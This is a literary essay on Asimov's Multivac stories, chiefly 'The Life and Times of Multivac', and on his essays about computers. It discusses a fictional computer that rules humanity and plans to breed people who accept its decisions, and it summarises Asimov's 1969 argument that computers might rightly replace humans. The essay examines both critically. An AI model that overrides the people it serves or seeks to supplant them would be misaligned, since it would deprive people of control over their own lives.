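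Some of those side issues worried people at the time, though. *The Best of Creative Computing* (Ahl, 1976) reprinted the story alongside articles called "Embezzler's Guide to the Computer" and "Putting Teeth Into Privacy Legislation", which are about what people might do to each other with computers. In Asimov's future nobody owns Multivac, profits from it or loses a job to it, so that subject doesn't come up.

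Another article in Ahl's volume covers the Altair 8800, a kit computer that *Popular Electronics* presented in the same month as Asimov's story. It cost $542 with 256 words of memory, and the article's author thought a hand-held computer for a few hundred dollars might be only a matter of time. Asimov's survivors also have computers at home, but Bakst says his is no help with a hard problem, so he has to go to Multivac.

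Asimov recalled in his collection *The Bicentennial Man and Other Stories* (1976) that, within a few weeks, more people told him they had read this story than any other he had written. That probably reflects the newspaper's huge readership more than the story's merits. Critics have been less enthusiastic. *The Ascent of Wonder*, an anthology of hard science fiction (the kind that stays close to real science), includes the story, but a *Publishers Weekly* review of the book lists Asimov among the famous writers whose stories there are "mostly lesser" ones.

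### Five million people and one judge

Computers saved what was left of humanity after the catastrophes, directed the recovery, and improved their own designs until they had all merged into Multivac. Five million people, about one for every 800 alive when the story appeared, now live scattered across the Earth "in perfect comfort". Fifty million robots, ten for each person, look after the planet, and Multivac has nearly a million outlets. Most of the old cities are gone, and Denver is now the name of a stretch of wild country where the robots maintain the ecology.

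People may live as they like, unless Multivac judges that this would reduce human happiness. Bakst, for example, who is in his nineties, has spent 23 years designing mathematical games. But in the text that Creative Computing reprinted, crimes include having a child illegally, taking up a life's work without permission, and any act against Multivac.

Multivac tries every case itself. It is so objective that the court has no prosecution or defense, only the accused and the evidence. At the start of the story, it is trying Simon Hines, who attacked an outlet while Bakst was present. The whole world can watch the trial. Hines loses all his work permits for two years. Nobody imprisons or hurts him, and he presumably goes on living in comfort without work.

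Multivac lets people discuss anything, including how much they would like to be rid of it, and prevents or punishes only acts. It tolerates a self-appointed Congress of fourteen people who have no power. Bakst once belonged to the Congress but left because all it could do was talk. He thinks Multivac allows this "precisely because talk was unimportant". In most countries, free speech matters because it may change what the government does, but these people can't vote Multivac out, and it doesn't take their advice.

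But the rule has a gap. Asking Multivac a question counts as talk, so nobody forbids it, yet a big enough question takes up so much of the computer's time that asking it is also an act.

### Noreen against Bakst

Noreen, who has lived with Bakst for five years, leaves him when he testifies against Hines. Two weeks later she returns to tell him that the Congress will put him on trial, and they argue about whether people should want Multivac at all.

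Noreen doesn't want the twentieth century back. She calls stories about it "demon tales" and grants that people needed Multivac to get through. But she argues that they have learned their lesson and that more help "will soften us to death". She says people would keep the robots, farms, mines and factories and run them themselves, well enough at first and better with practice. She thinks they need the effort in any case to stay alive.

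If she is right about the softening, waiting is dangerous, because people who put off independence until they feel ready will be less ready every year. She is also right that they have little freedom to choose their work. They may do anything "as long as it's unimportant", and Multivac can take even that away, as it has just done to Hines.

Bakst asks Noreen whether she has forgotten what the world used to be like. The catastrophes support his case, since nearly everyone died when human beings ran the world. Multivac rescued the rest and gave them a clean planet and safe, happy lives of a century or more. Its courts are fairer than human ones were, and its punishments are less crude. When he asks how well people would run things, Noreen can only predict that they would do "well enough", which is a weak answer with five million lives at stake.

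They disagree mainly about whether people can still look after themselves, and neither can find out while Multivac is doing it for them. The safest test would be to have people take over one farm or factory, but nobody suggests this, and Multivac might not have permitted it.

The Congress's behavior doesn't help Noreen's case. Its members are both Bakst's accusers and his judges. If they convict him, nobody will see him, speak to him or answer him, and Multivac won't force anyone to. Noreen expects that he will then lose the ability to think, which is far worse than two years without a permit. At the trial, Eldred, who is about 120 and has what little authority there is, says they know Bakst's arguments by heart and don't want to hear them again. Bakst has to insist before they let him speak.

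On a second reading, Bakst is clearly holding something back. He longs to explain why his games matter but doesn't know how to do so safely, because Multivac keeps track of everything. His praise of the computer is partly meant for Multivac to hear. It is still a good argument, though, and he never answers it, and once Multivac is gone he faces the question "How well?" himself.

His games also weaken Noreen's argument, though neither of them mentions this. She mocks them as lines on paper, but they are the most important work any human in the story does. But Multivac permits them only because it also wrongly thinks they are unimportant, so she is right that it allows people nothing it considers important.

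### How Bakst earns Multivac's trust

Bakst thinks Hines was a fool, because an outlet can protect itself and smashing one would have achieved nothing. Bakst wants to reach a particular place in Denver where he believes a small break would bring down the whole computer. Multivac knows about this weak point and guards it with electronics and robots. Bakst therefore needs Multivac to trust him enough to let him near it, and to be too busy to notice what he does there.

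Bakst has been preparing since he left the Congress, and leaving was a way to gain Multivac's good will. Then Hines attacks in front of him, before Bakst is ready. If Bakst stays silent, he becomes an accessory and his work is wasted. Multivac already knows what Hines did, but Bakst's testimony shows it which side he appears to be on.

Hines may also have lost two years of work because of it. Noreen believes Multivac would have suspended the sentence if no human witness had come forward. Bakst says it would not have done so for an attack on itself, and Asimov leaves the question open. Bakst adds that Hines "deserved it", which could be part of the act or real anger at a man who nearly ruined everything.

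Anyone can ask an outlet a question, but an interview needs Multivac's consent, and according to the text in Creative Computing the computer has grown "chary" of its time. It has capacity to spare, but it has become more aware of its own worth and less patient with trivial matters. Bakst applies without much confidence, then flies to the nearest substation instead of sending his image, because he feels he will be closer to Multivac there.

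Asimov describes the meeting in religious language. Multivac speaks in a "still, small voice" instead of its ordinary one, as God does with Elijah in the English Bible, and for a moment Bakst thinks it may appear as "the brain made flesh". It welcomes him and says that other people disapprove of him. He replies that this doesn't matter, since he accepts its decisions as good for the species. Multivac wants to know why so many people can't understand that, and says it hasn't finished analyzing the problem.

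Multivac works hard to make people happy, but they resent it, and it doesn't know why. Bakst proposes a way to end the resentment even if Multivac never understands it.

### A problem too big to finish

Bakst starts with the mathematics, saying that his study of gene combinations has produced problems he can't solve. He hears an odd clicking and fears that Multivac is suppressing a laugh. Multivac then explains that the task is hopeless because a human cell has six billion different genes, each with about fifty variations. In the passage as Creative Computing printed it, a list of all the combinations would hardly have begun by the end of the longest possible lifetime of the universe.

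The figure of six billion is wrong, but the conclusion still holds. A human cell has about twenty thousand genes that carry instructions for proteins. Asimov, who had taught biochemistry, may have been thinking of base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, which number roughly six billion. Two genes with fifty variations each can combine in 50 × 50, or 2,500, ways, three genes in 125,000 ways, and *n* genes in 50ⁿ ways. For twenty thousand genes, the number of combinations is about 34,000 digits long, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

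Bakst answers that Multivac doesn't need a complete list. Some combinations are more probable than others, and by "building probability upon probability" Multivac could ignore most of them. He wants help with the method. This is clever bait because it makes an impossible job look like a very large one. Multivac objects that the work would still take a lot of time and asks how it could justify that to itself.

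He then tells Multivac how the answer could be used. The right combination of genes might produce people who were more content to leave decisions to Multivac, more willing to believe that it meant to make them happy, and "more eager to be happy". In the reprint edited by Ahl, Multivac replies, "It is . . . good", and agrees to spend some time on the problem. The reply resembles God's judgment of the world in Genesis, and Multivac is about to redesign mankind. The pause could also express surprise, or pleasure at the idea.

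During the next two months, small things go wrong with the world's technology. Calls break off, and Bakst loses his connection to Noreen three times before it holds. Multivac has assigned all its spare circuits to the gene problem and is gradually putting less effort into running the world. By its own standards, it can justify almost any temporary neglect, because a dropped call briefly bothers a few people, while a contented breed would be happier for as long as the species lasted.

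Noreen sees the danger at once when Bakst explains this to the Congress. She says the distraction can't last. Multivac will either decide that the problem has no solution or find one, in which case their slavery will be permanent. Bakst is relying on the problem being endless.

That was a serious gamble, and Bakst was lucky that Multivac preferred to do the mathematics. Multivac needed only a good enough combination of genes, not the best possible one, and farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. It already decides who may have children, so it could have started by giving permits to the people who complained least.

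### Breeding people to be happy

The members of the Congress find out about the proposal by asking Multivac, which doesn't seem to think it has anything to hide. They charge Bakst with betraying all mankind. Still playing innocent, he asks whether breeding "a more contented humanity" is a betrayal.

There is a case for Bakst's plan. As he describes it, the new people would be no worse off than the present ones in any respect, and would also be cheerful about Multivac's decisions. Nobody would have to suffer or die to make room for them. If happiness is what matters, and these people really would be happier, it is hard to identify anyone the plan would harm.

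But it is just as hard to name anyone who gains. Under the plan, Noreen and Hines would stay as resentful as before for the rest of their lives, and in time people who didn't mind Multivac would replace them. The average would improve because the complainers had died out, even though Multivac had met none of their complaints.

Multivac's reasoning is also circular. It decides what makes people happy, and it has decided that accepting its decisions is one of those things. Bakst tells the Congress that, in Multivac's view, nothing could increase human happiness more. Multivac can then treat every objection to its rule as unhappiness in the person who objects, without considering whether the objection is correct.

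Multivac admits that it doesn't know why people resent it. The reason might be foolish, or they might have noticed a real fault, such as having nothing important to do. Their resentment is its best evidence that a fault exists. Breeding people for cheerful agreement would also remove that evidence. If Multivac then made a serious mistake, nobody would be inclined to point it out.

Aldous Huxley described a society like this in *Brave New World* (1932), where the state breeds and trains people to enjoy the lives it has assigned them. One of Huxley's rulers knows exactly what the world has given up for stability and can defend the bargain. Multivac doesn't see that there is a bargain, and it asks Bakst only about the time the work would take.

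The Congress has the right instinct about the proposal but doesn't argue the point. Eldred says the others regard what Bakst calls security as slavery. Bakst evidently agrees, because he chose the proposal to appeal to Multivac and never wanted it to succeed. The proposal works as bait because Multivac sincerely wants humans to be happy. A computer that wanted only power would have had less reason to neglect its own defenses.

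### Does every network have a fatal point?

Bakst's other mathematical game is about networks. He tells the Congress he has shown that however "complicated and redundant" a network is, there must be one place into which all its currents can run "under particular circumstances". If somebody interferes with that place, other parts become overloaded, break down and overload still more parts, until nothing is left. He compares this process, which engineers call a cascading failure, to a fatal stroke.

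A single fault can disable a real network. In November 1965, a badly set relay near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five power lines that ran toward Toronto. The other four couldn't carry the extra load and shut down within seconds, and the disturbance spread until about thirty million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States had no electricity. But this shows only that some networks have a fatal point at some moments, while Bakst says that all of them do.

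If he means that losing one point always splits a network, he is wrong. If four computers form a ring, each linked to two neighbors, removing any one leaves the other three connected in a line. In a line of four, losing either of the middle two cuts off the computer at the nearer end, but a designer can fix that by linking the two ends to make a ring.

His argument from overload is better, though the result depends on how much spare capacity the computers have. If the four computers each carry 60 units of work and one fails, splitting its work equally raises the load on each of the other three to 80.

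| Limit of each computer | Work before the failure | Work after one fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 60 each | 80 each | The other three keep running. |
| 70 units | 60 each | 80 each | All three are overloaded, and the ring fails. |
| 100 units, with extra work filling the spare capacity | 100 each | about 133 each | All three are overloaded, and the ring fails. |

The first row disproves the general claim, because no single loss can bring that ring down. Larger networks are easier to protect. If *n* computers each carry a load *L* and one fails, each of the others carries *nL*/(*n* − 1). If the hundred divisions of Multivac's brain shared the work equally and each carried 60 units, losing one would raise the load on each of the others to only 60.6.

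Equal sharing is a favorable assumption for Multivac, however, because in a real network the extra load often goes to the nearest neighbors. In the ring of four, the two computers beside the failed one would then split its 60 units and carry 90 each, while the one opposite stayed at 60. With a limit of 85, the ring would survive if the work spread evenly but fail if it went to the neighbors. So someone who knew how Multivac's links ran, as Bakst does, might well find a point that mattered much more than the rest.

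The third row shows how the two halves of his plan could fit together. He tells the Congress that the gene problem is meant to distract Multivac while he gets past its guards. But the problem also fills the spare circuits that a network needs to survive a loss. Multivac could have survived the damage in an ordinary month, but might not when it is working at its limit. This may be what he means by "particular circumstances", although Asimov never makes the connection.

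Even then, Multivac could easily bring the load in the ring back to 80 by dropping the gene problem, which nobody urgently needs solved. Asimov doesn't explain why it fails to do this. Perhaps it breaks down too quickly to react.

It is also odd that Multivac knows about the weak point and guards it instead of removing it. Multivac has redesigned itself many times and should be able to add another link or some reserve capacity. If Bakst's theorem is true in the world of the story, no redesign could help, and guarding the weak point is the best Multivac can do. If the theorem is false, Multivac has made the same mistake as Bakst.

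He isn't sure he has the right place, because the proof shows only that a fatal point exists, not where it is. As he pulls the joint apart, he wishes he had had more time to make certain.

### The silence in Denver

Bakst explains all this to the Congress as he strolls toward the grid, the fourteen images moving with him. Then he yanks the joint loose, and the soft noise of the computer stops for good. He announces that Multivac has burned out, that nobody can rebuild it, and that he has given them their freedom. In the last lines that Creative Computing printed, the others only stare at him, and he asks, "Isn't that what you want?"

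Bakst's proof that Multivac is dead is a few seconds of quiet at one of its centers. Robots are still working in the distance, though they might only be finishing their last orders. The images are harder to explain, because calls had broken up when Multivac was merely distracted, yet fourteen images now continue without it. A suspicious reader could conclude that part of the machine has survived. More likely, Asimov needed an audience for the last line, and he clearly means the destruction to be real.

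Publishers Weekly's *Isaac Asimov* (1992), a review of one of his collections, takes the silence to mean that the humans are dazed and not ready to be responsible for their own lives. This is the most natural reading. The members of the Congress have talked about freedom for years, but only while nothing could come of it. Now people must direct fifty million robots and feed the world, and nobody in the story has ever had to do either. On this reading, Bakst was right about people when he argued with Noreen, and has just acted against his own better judgment.

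They may be in shock. Asimov describes each of them as "stupefied" by something so sudden and enormous, and the story ends moments later. They came to condemn a traitor, and he turns out to be the only one of them who has done anything. Most people would need more than a few seconds to take that in. Noreen at least has some idea of what to do next, because she told him over lunch that people could run the farms and factories, and her silence doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

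They may also be appalled at what he has done without them. Bakst decided alone what was good for everyone, hid his reasons, and made a change that no one can reverse, which is worse than most of what they accuse Multivac of. Noreen had told him plainly that people no longer needed the computer, but she spoke for a self-appointed group of fourteen, and the other five million had no say. Bakst could hardly have asked them, because Multivac would have heard.

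Shock is enough to explain the first few seconds of silence. But Asimov must have meant more, or he could have ended the story with the announcement of freedom. Instead, Bakst notices the silence, tells the Congress sharply that it has what it talked about, and only then asks, "uncertainly", whether it was what they wanted.

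## What Asimov said about powerful computers outside the stories

In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), people get rid of a computer that has kept them safe. In a 1969 essay, Asimov had argued that people might be the ones who should disappear. By 1983 he preferred to think that people and computers would work together, and in 1988 he said on television that computers would help children learn whatever they liked.

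These statements bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a computer would be kind, whether it would have any right to govern, and whether it would govern from one underground hall or through a machine in every home. A computer could be kind without having any right to govern, and it could govern through either arrangement.

| Date | Occasion | Will computers be kind? | Should they be in charge? | One big computer or many? |
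|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | "And It Will Serve Us Right" | Yes, if people design them to be | They may replace people, who deserve it | Not discussed |
| Probably 1970s | "Our Intelligent Servants" | They could be | They may replace people | A giant one would work |
| 1983 | Lecture for NASA's anniversary | Yes, with safeguards | No, they should cooperate with people | Each child should have access |
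| Probably 1980s | "Reflections on Personal Computers" | They are tools | No | Personal computers |
| 1988 | Conversation with Bill Moyers | Not discussed | Learners should choose for themselves | An outlet in every home |

### "And It Will Serve Us Right"

The essay first appeared in *Psychology Today* in April 1969, in a special issue on man and machines. People's Computer Company (1978) reprinted it in its magazine for computer hobbyists.

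Asimov starts with his father, who was delighted by his sons' success. When Asimov told him that, with an education, he could have done as well himself, his father replied that nobody is jealous when a pupil surpasses his teacher or a son surpasses his father. Asimov doubts this, because his father never had the chance to make a name for himself and so had no fame to lose. Asimov isn't sure he would be as generous if he learned he would enter literary history only as the father of a much greater writer.

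He then turns to fathers who had more at stake. Philip of Macedon and Frederick William I of Prussia built up the kingdoms that Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great inherited, and each hated his son. In Greek myth, Cronos overthrows his father and swallows his own children to avoid the same fate, but his wife hides Zeus, who overthrows him. Zeus gives up the sea nymph Thetis when he hears that her son will be mightier than his father. Asimov thinks people fear robots for the same reason. He finds the religious explanation, that a man-made being would have no soul, too sophisticated to account for such a basic fear.

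Asimov said he didn't share the fear that robots would hurt people because there was no rivalry between him and his father. He thought a robot wouldn't hurt a man because people would design it not to. It bothered him that the computer Hal kills people in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he called this a step backward.

Asimov sees that a computer might obey all Three Laws of Robotics and still be "dangerous psychologically" by forcing people to admit that they were inferior. They might have to hand over the universe to a "kindly and regretful but inexorably demanding son". The Multivac of the 1975 story fits this description very well, except that it shows no regret.

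Asimov answers people who say this can't happen. He concedes that the best computer of 1969 was an "idiot child" beside a human brain, but notes that the brain had taken about three billion years to evolve, while electronic computers were only thirty years old. He argues that a brain has a finite number of cells, each of finite complexity, in a finite arrangement, so a computer with as many parts, equally complex and equally well connected, could do whatever a brain can do, including works of genius. Anyone who denies this, in his view, has to believe that a brain contains something besides its cells and their connections. He adds that it would then be easier to design a better computer than to breed a better brain.

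Progress could also be very fast. Asimov imagines a computer that can design another slightly more complex than itself. The new computer would be a slightly better designer, so it could design a third, and so on. He calls this the "computer explosion" and compares it to a diverging series, a sum that grows beyond any limit as one adds terms. The first computer could be much simpler than a brain, so for all he knew the explosion could start the next year.

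Asimov doesn't show that the improvements would add up without limit. They would if each computer improved on the last by at least the same amount. But if each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … times the first improvement, and would never reach twice the first. The chain could go on forever without coming near a human brain. Asimov assumes that better designers will keep finding large enough improvements, and he may be right, but improvements could also become harder to find.

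This part of the essay matches his fiction. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are the result of ten such steps, and each Universal AC in "The Last Question" designs its successor.

Finally, Asimov asks what would be wrong with computers taking over. Fish took over from trilobites, reptiles from amphibians, and mammals from reptiles. People approve of this history because it leads to them, but he sees no reason for the succession to stop with humans. The only difference this time is that people can design their successor. The world then had 3.4 billion people, and he expected seven billion by 2010, which was almost exactly right. He thought people were poisoning the planet and threatening it with nuclear war. "If ever a species needed to be replaced," he writes, it is ours. His only worry is that the computers may come too late, when nothing worth taking over is left.

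### Would it be a loss?

Asimov considers what the planet would gain and says almost nothing about what people would lose. He doesn't explain how people would disappear or whether they would have to. His examples from evolution don't require their disappearance, since older kinds of animals, such as frogs, still exist. The examples also don't show that a takeover would be good, only that people who are pleased with evolution so far can't easily object to more of it.

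The essay also shifts from envy, which a father can get over, as Asimov's father did, to the replacement of a whole species. That is a different kind of loss, because a father can be happy that his son is a better writer without agreeing that the son should replace him.

It is hard to tell how serious Asimov was. The title sounds like a scolding, and the last paragraphs may be meant mainly to shame readers into behaving better. When Moyers asked him about overpopulation in 1988, he recommended giving women equal status, which he expected to lower the birth rate. He also wanted governments to cooperate against pollution and the loss of the ozone layer. These proposals suggest that he had not given up on humanity. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting has a transcript of that half of the conversation, from October 17, under the title *A World of Ideas; 126; Isaac Asimov Part 1 of 2*.

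Asimov repeated the idea in "Our Intelligent Servants", so it wasn't just a passing joke. Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov*, on an Israeli science site, presents that essay with a later one and gives rough dates about fifteen years apart. In the earlier essay, Asimov suggests that computers might be as kind as they were intelligent. They would let people die out instead of killing them, perhaps keeping a few as pets or to preserve the species.

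He also makes a technical case for a computer as large as Multivac or larger. Nerve signals travel at about 100 meters per second, so they would take two and a half minutes to cross a brain 15 kilometers wide, which would make it too slow to be useful. Electrical signals travel at up to 300,000 kilometers per second and could cross a computer 600 kilometers wide in a five-hundredth of a second. If designers couldn't make a computer's parts as small as a brain's, they could make the computer bigger.

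### Two kinds of intelligence

In 1983, Asimov lectured on computers in a series for NASA's twenty-fifth anniversary. *The Impact of Science on Society* (Burke, Bergman and Asimov, 1985) includes an edited transcript. He told his listeners that the answer to whether computers would leave people behind depended on their mood. In a cynical mood, they might say that people had been cruel and destructive for long enough, and that anything wiser was welcome to take over. He had concluded this in his 1969 essay, but in the lecture he treated it as only one possible answer and spent most of his time on another.

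Asimov said the human brain has ten billion neurons, each connected to between 50 and 500 others. Each neuron is a complicated system of molecules that nobody fully understands, not just an on/off switch. So a computer with as many switches as a brain has neurons, connected just as intricately, might still be unable to do what a brain does. This is consistent with the 1969 argument, which required parts as complex as brain cells, but he had changed his estimate of how hard it would be to make them.

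Asimov also doubted that anyone would want to build a computer to write stories. He thought such an enormously complex machine would be wasteful when there were plenty of unemployed writers, whom society had obtained free of charge "by the usual process". He compared it to a walking machine, which an engineer can build but which has little point when people walk so easily. People use wheels to travel long distances, but not to get from the bedroom to the bathroom. His argument is weaker now that computers write stories at very little cost.

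Asimov concluded that people should supply the intuition and imagination and leave the arithmetic and filing to computers. People and computers would go out to the stars together, each needing the other. "There will be two, not one of us," he said, and he liked the thought. In "The Last Question", human minds fuse with the computer, and the narrator calls this a gain. That is hard to reconcile with the lecture, unless Asimov thought such a fusion would be bad in the near future but good after trillions of years.

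Asimov made much the same argument in "Reflections on Personal Computers", the later of the two essays that Hayadan reprints. He says a computer only brings out an answer that its data and instructions already contain. It gives wrong answers when people give it wrong data, and a human being is better at noticing that an answer looks wrong. In "The Machine That Won the War", Henderson and Jablonsky both rely on a feeling that something is wrong.

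According to Hayadan, Asimov had changed his mind because the personal computer turned out to be a tool and not a substitute for human reason. Hayadan is probably right about the direction of the change, but perhaps too definite. Asimov still thought it conceivable that computers would one day have every human skill, though not in the foreseeable future. In the 1983 lecture, he also presented both views to the same audience within a few minutes.

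### Kindness as a safety feature

Asimov's opinion on whether computers would be kind changed much less. In his 1982 introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he describes his robots as industrial products that "matter-of-fact engineers" built with safety features. A year later he said the Three Laws apply to every tool: it should be safe to use, do its job, and survive to be used again.

By then a robot had killed a young mechanic at a factory in Japan, and Asimov discussed the accident with the NASA audience. The factory had surrounded the robot with a fence, and opening the gate cut off the power. The mechanic jumped over the fence to save a second or two, turned the robot off by hand, and apparently hit the "on" switch with his elbow while working on it. Reporters from all over the United States telephoned Asimov to ask what had happened to the First Law. He told the audience that industrial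 robots were only computerized levers, too simple to contain the Laws, so the gate had to protect people instead.

On this view, a computer is safe if people design it well and use it properly. The Multivac stories are different, because Asimov never gives Multivac the Three Laws as built-in rules, and in "All the Troubles of the World" it risks a worldwide collapse despite decades of loyal service. He also doesn't suggest in the 1969 essay, the lecture or the conversation with Moyers that people's secrets and troubles might burden a computer. In the lecture he imagines people putting an arm around a computer and saying "Hello, friend", but he doesn't consider what the computer would want from the friendship.

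According to Aberystwyth University, Asimov said he thought of his fictional robots as conscious beings, so he could have considered whether a real computer might suffer as Multivac does. But his nonfiction is mostly about what computers would do to or for people, and it doesn't support the idea that he expected a real one to suffer.

### Who would be in charge?

In his nonfiction, Asimov comes closest to recommending rule by computers when he suggests that they might replace people, whereas Multivac's government exists to look after people. In 1988, when Moyers asked what the next president should tell Americans, Asimov talked about global problems and the need for nations to cooperate on them. Later he said that it might be enough for leaders and opinion makers to think that way, since ordinary people might follow them. He didn't suggest replacing the leaders with a computer. His nonfiction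 therefore gives little support to the view in Asimov Reviews that "Franchise" reflects a belief in computers as guardians of people's future.

Asimov thought that people already depended on computers too much to stop using them easily. He said in 1983 that if every computer on Earth disappeared, large industries would soon fail, the army couldn't do its work, and the government could collect only the taxes that people volunteered. Gulliman, the official in the 1958 story, similarly expects government to collapse if Multivac stops even briefly. Asimov added that his publisher, Doubleday, had removed its old computer system before the new one worked, and nobody could tell him how many copies of his next novel were in the shops. But the company had been getting along without a computer for a few weeks, and he admitted that this might ruin his theory.

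Asimov worried less that computers would seize power than that frightened people would refuse to use them. He called their fear the "Frankenstein complex". Aberystwyth University quotes him describing it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", which he extended to computers, and notes that he admitted to being a technophile. In a lecture, he called himself a "cockeyed optimist" but said that ordinary people's suspicion might still prevent a computerized society.

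A large part of Noreen's complaint in "The Life and Times of Multivac" is about what people would do all day, and Asimov had worried about this too. According to the ABA Journal, he predicted in *The New York Times* in 1964 that automation would eliminate routine jobs and could have serious emotional consequences. By 1983 he was more hopeful. He said that the few people who could read in the Middle Ages would have insisted that peasants and nobles could never learn, but mass education proved them wrong. He thought creativity might likewise become as common as literacy once people no longer spent their lives on assembly lines.

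He also told his audience that he made his own indexes, spending whole evenings alphabetizing the cards, although his publisher begged him to leave the job to an expert. He said he wouldn't let a computer do it even if someone designed one for the purpose. Noreen similarly wants people, rather than a computer, to run farms and factories.

### A computer outlet in every home

Smithsonian magazine's *If Isaac Asimov Had Named The Smartphone* says that Radio Shack supplied Asimov's first home computer, a TRS-80 Model II, and that the boxes stood unopened for a week until an employee came to set it up. He loved his typewriter and wasn't impressed at first, but he later appeared in advertisements for the company's pocket computer. His enthusiasm for small computers in the 1980s was probably sincere, though he also had a business reason to express it.

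On New Year's Eve 1982, Asimov discussed the future on a television news program. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts the Future in 1982* (2024) takes its headline from his prediction that computers would be "at the center of everything". This does not necessarily mean he expected one central computer, since telephones were also at the center of business life, and there were many separate telephones.

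He was more specific in his conversation with Moyers, *Isaac Asimov on His Hopes for the Future (Part Two)* (1988), where he looked forward to "computer outlets in every home, each of them hooked up to enormous libraries". Rich families had once hired tutors, who could adapt their lessons to each child. Schools then taught everyone, but they had to teach a whole class the same thing at the same speed. He thought a computer could give every child something like a tutor. A boy who cared only about baseball could start there and might become interested in mathematics through batting averages. Children would still go to school for what everyone needs to know, and adults could keep learning all their lives.

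Moyers objected that the country didn't even provide poor children with good classrooms. Asimov answered that access would be unequal at first but would spread, as clean water, cars and telephones had.

This is only partly a move away from Multivac. Asimov had used the word "outlet" in the stories for Multivac's public terminals, and his outlets of 1988 still lead to huge stores of knowledge elsewhere. But the choice of what to ask has moved into the home. Each student would be the "sole dictator" of what he studied, whereas in the 1975 story Multivac decides who may take up a life's work. In the 1958 story, people who use the booths also give up some of their privacy. Neither Moyers nor Asimov discussed who might keep a record of what children looked up at home.

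### How far to trust his memories

In *Robot Dreams* (1986), Asimov recalled thinking that a better computer needed more vacuum tubes. If that alone explains Multivac's size, he chose a central computer because he misjudged the technology, not because he thought one machine ought to run the world. But he also liked to say that he had foreseen the pocket computer. In the 1983 lecture, as Burke and colleagues printed it, he dated this to 1950, when he gave a character in *Foundation* a small "tabulator pad". If so, he had imagined a small computer five years before the first Multivac story. He may not have connected the two ideas, since he admitted describing only the outside of the pad.

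His explanations of the Three Laws also changed with the audience. He told the readers of *Psychology Today* that his good relationship with his father had kept him from fearing robots. He told the NASA audience that he was tired of stories about menacing or pitiful robots, and that engineers put safeguards in everything, as a sword has a hilt to protect the hand. Both explanations may be true, but he gave them about thirty or forty years after devising the laws, and each was one its audience would particularly enjoy.

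The dates of Asimov's remarks can also be unclear. Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes him asking who says that all teachers must be human "or even animate". The quotation comes from a book published in 1990, but the book is a collection, and Locus dates the first appearances of his essays on robots from 1954 to 1990. He may therefore have written the line years before he met Moyers, although it sounds like a follow-up to their conversation.

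## How the stories compare and whether they show a change of view

Ten of the stories describe Multivac's power and wishes in enough detail to compare. "None stated" in the table means that Asimov gives the computer no wish of its own.

| Story | What Multivac controls | What it knows about people | Who can overrule it | What it wants | How its service ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Question" (March 1955) | Nothing | General facts | Two technicians with a lever | To know who it is | A technician shuts it off, perhaps briefly |
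| "Franchise" (August 1955) | American elections | Most of what decides a vote | Nobody in the story | None stated | It continues |
| "The Last Question" (November 1956) | At first nothing, later all remaining energy | In the end, everything in every mind | Nobody tries | To answer the question | It starts a new universe |
| "Jokester" (December 1956) | Nothing | Whatever its users tell it | The people who choose its questions | None stated | It continues |
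| "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) | The economy and crime prevention | Every adult's secrets | Officials, barely | To die | Its attempt fails |
| "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) | In theory, a war | False figures | Three officials | None stated | It goes idle until peacetime work arrives |
| "Key Item" (1968) | Little that matters to the plot | Little that matters to the plot | Nobody can make it work | Courtesy | It stops, then resumes |
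| "The Life and Times of Multivac" (January 1975) | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Nobody | Human happiness | A man destroys it |
| "Point of View" (July 1975) | Nothing, but the world relies on its answers | Not stated | Engineers who don't dare shut it down | Probably time to play | It continues |
| "True Love" (1977) | Job assignments | Data on every human being | Its programmer, until his arrest | A particular woman | It continues |

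Only the column of wishes suggests a trend. Multivac has a wish in all four stories from 1968 on, but in only three of the six before that. This is weak evidence, because if the ten stories had come out in random order, the last four would all have had a wish one time in six (20 of the 120 possible arrangements). The table also leaves out two later stories, "It Is Coming" and "Potential", which would weaken the pattern because they are mainly about what people want from the computer.

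What Multivac knows about people predicts trouble in a story better than the story's date does. It has personal information on everybody in the stories of 1958, January 1975 and 1977. In the first it tries to kill itself, in the second it agrees to redesign mankind, and in the third one of its programs sends a man to jail. "The Last Question" is a large exception, because AC ends up containing every human mind and does no harm with them.

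### From trust to distrust

The simplest account of the series is that Asimov began by trusting a central computer and ended by distrusting it. His three main stories fit this account well. The computer restarts the universe in the 1956 story, nearly wrecks civilization in the 1958 story, and has to be removed in the 1975 story. If we start with Susan Calvin's praise of the Machines in 1950, trust in the computer declines with each story.

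The spacing of the dates weakens the case for a change of view. The shift from a computer that saves everything to one that risks everything came in the 17 months between "The Last Question" and "All the Troubles of the World", and "The Life and Times of Multivac" didn't appear until almost 17 years later. Asimov could have changed his mind that quickly, but two magazine stories with different endings are weak evidence that he did.

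The mood also varied within a single year. "Someday", in which a mistreated storytelling machine ends with something like a threat, appeared in 1956, as did "The Last Question". Six months after *The New York Times* published the story in which people destroy Multivac, Asimov invited Boy Scouts to sympathize with the overworked computer in "Point of View". If the January story recorded a loss of trust, Asimov had either regained that trust by July or left his worries out of a story for children.

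The starting point was also less trusting than Calvin makes it sound. Deseret News, in a March 2026 article on "The Evitable Conflict", concludes that Asimov leaves readers to decide between Calvin's delight at the Machines' rule and Stephen Byerley's horror. That is a little too neutral, since Calvin is the heroine of the book and wins most of her arguments. But Asimov had plainly already thought of the objection to the Machines' rule by 1950.

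A bigger problem is that "distrust" could mean two things here. If it means doubting that the computer is honest and well-meaning, the 1958 story is the most distrustful of the three, because Multivac misleads the officials and uses a boy to attack itself. The 1975 Multivac does neither, and it tells the Congress about the breeding plan when they ask. Bakst is the one who deceives. He says in Creative Computing's text that "only with trust is there the possibility of betrayal", meaning Multivac's trust in him. In this sense of "distrust", Asimov's computer became more trustworthy between 1958 and 1975.

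The account fits the stories better if "distrust" means doubting that any computer, however kind, should have so much power. Nobody in the 1958 story questions Multivac's authority, but in the 1975 story Noreen questions it directly and tells Bakst, "We live worthlessly now." This is the best evidence for a change of view, though Asimov gives Bakst good answers and ends the story with people who may not want their freedom.

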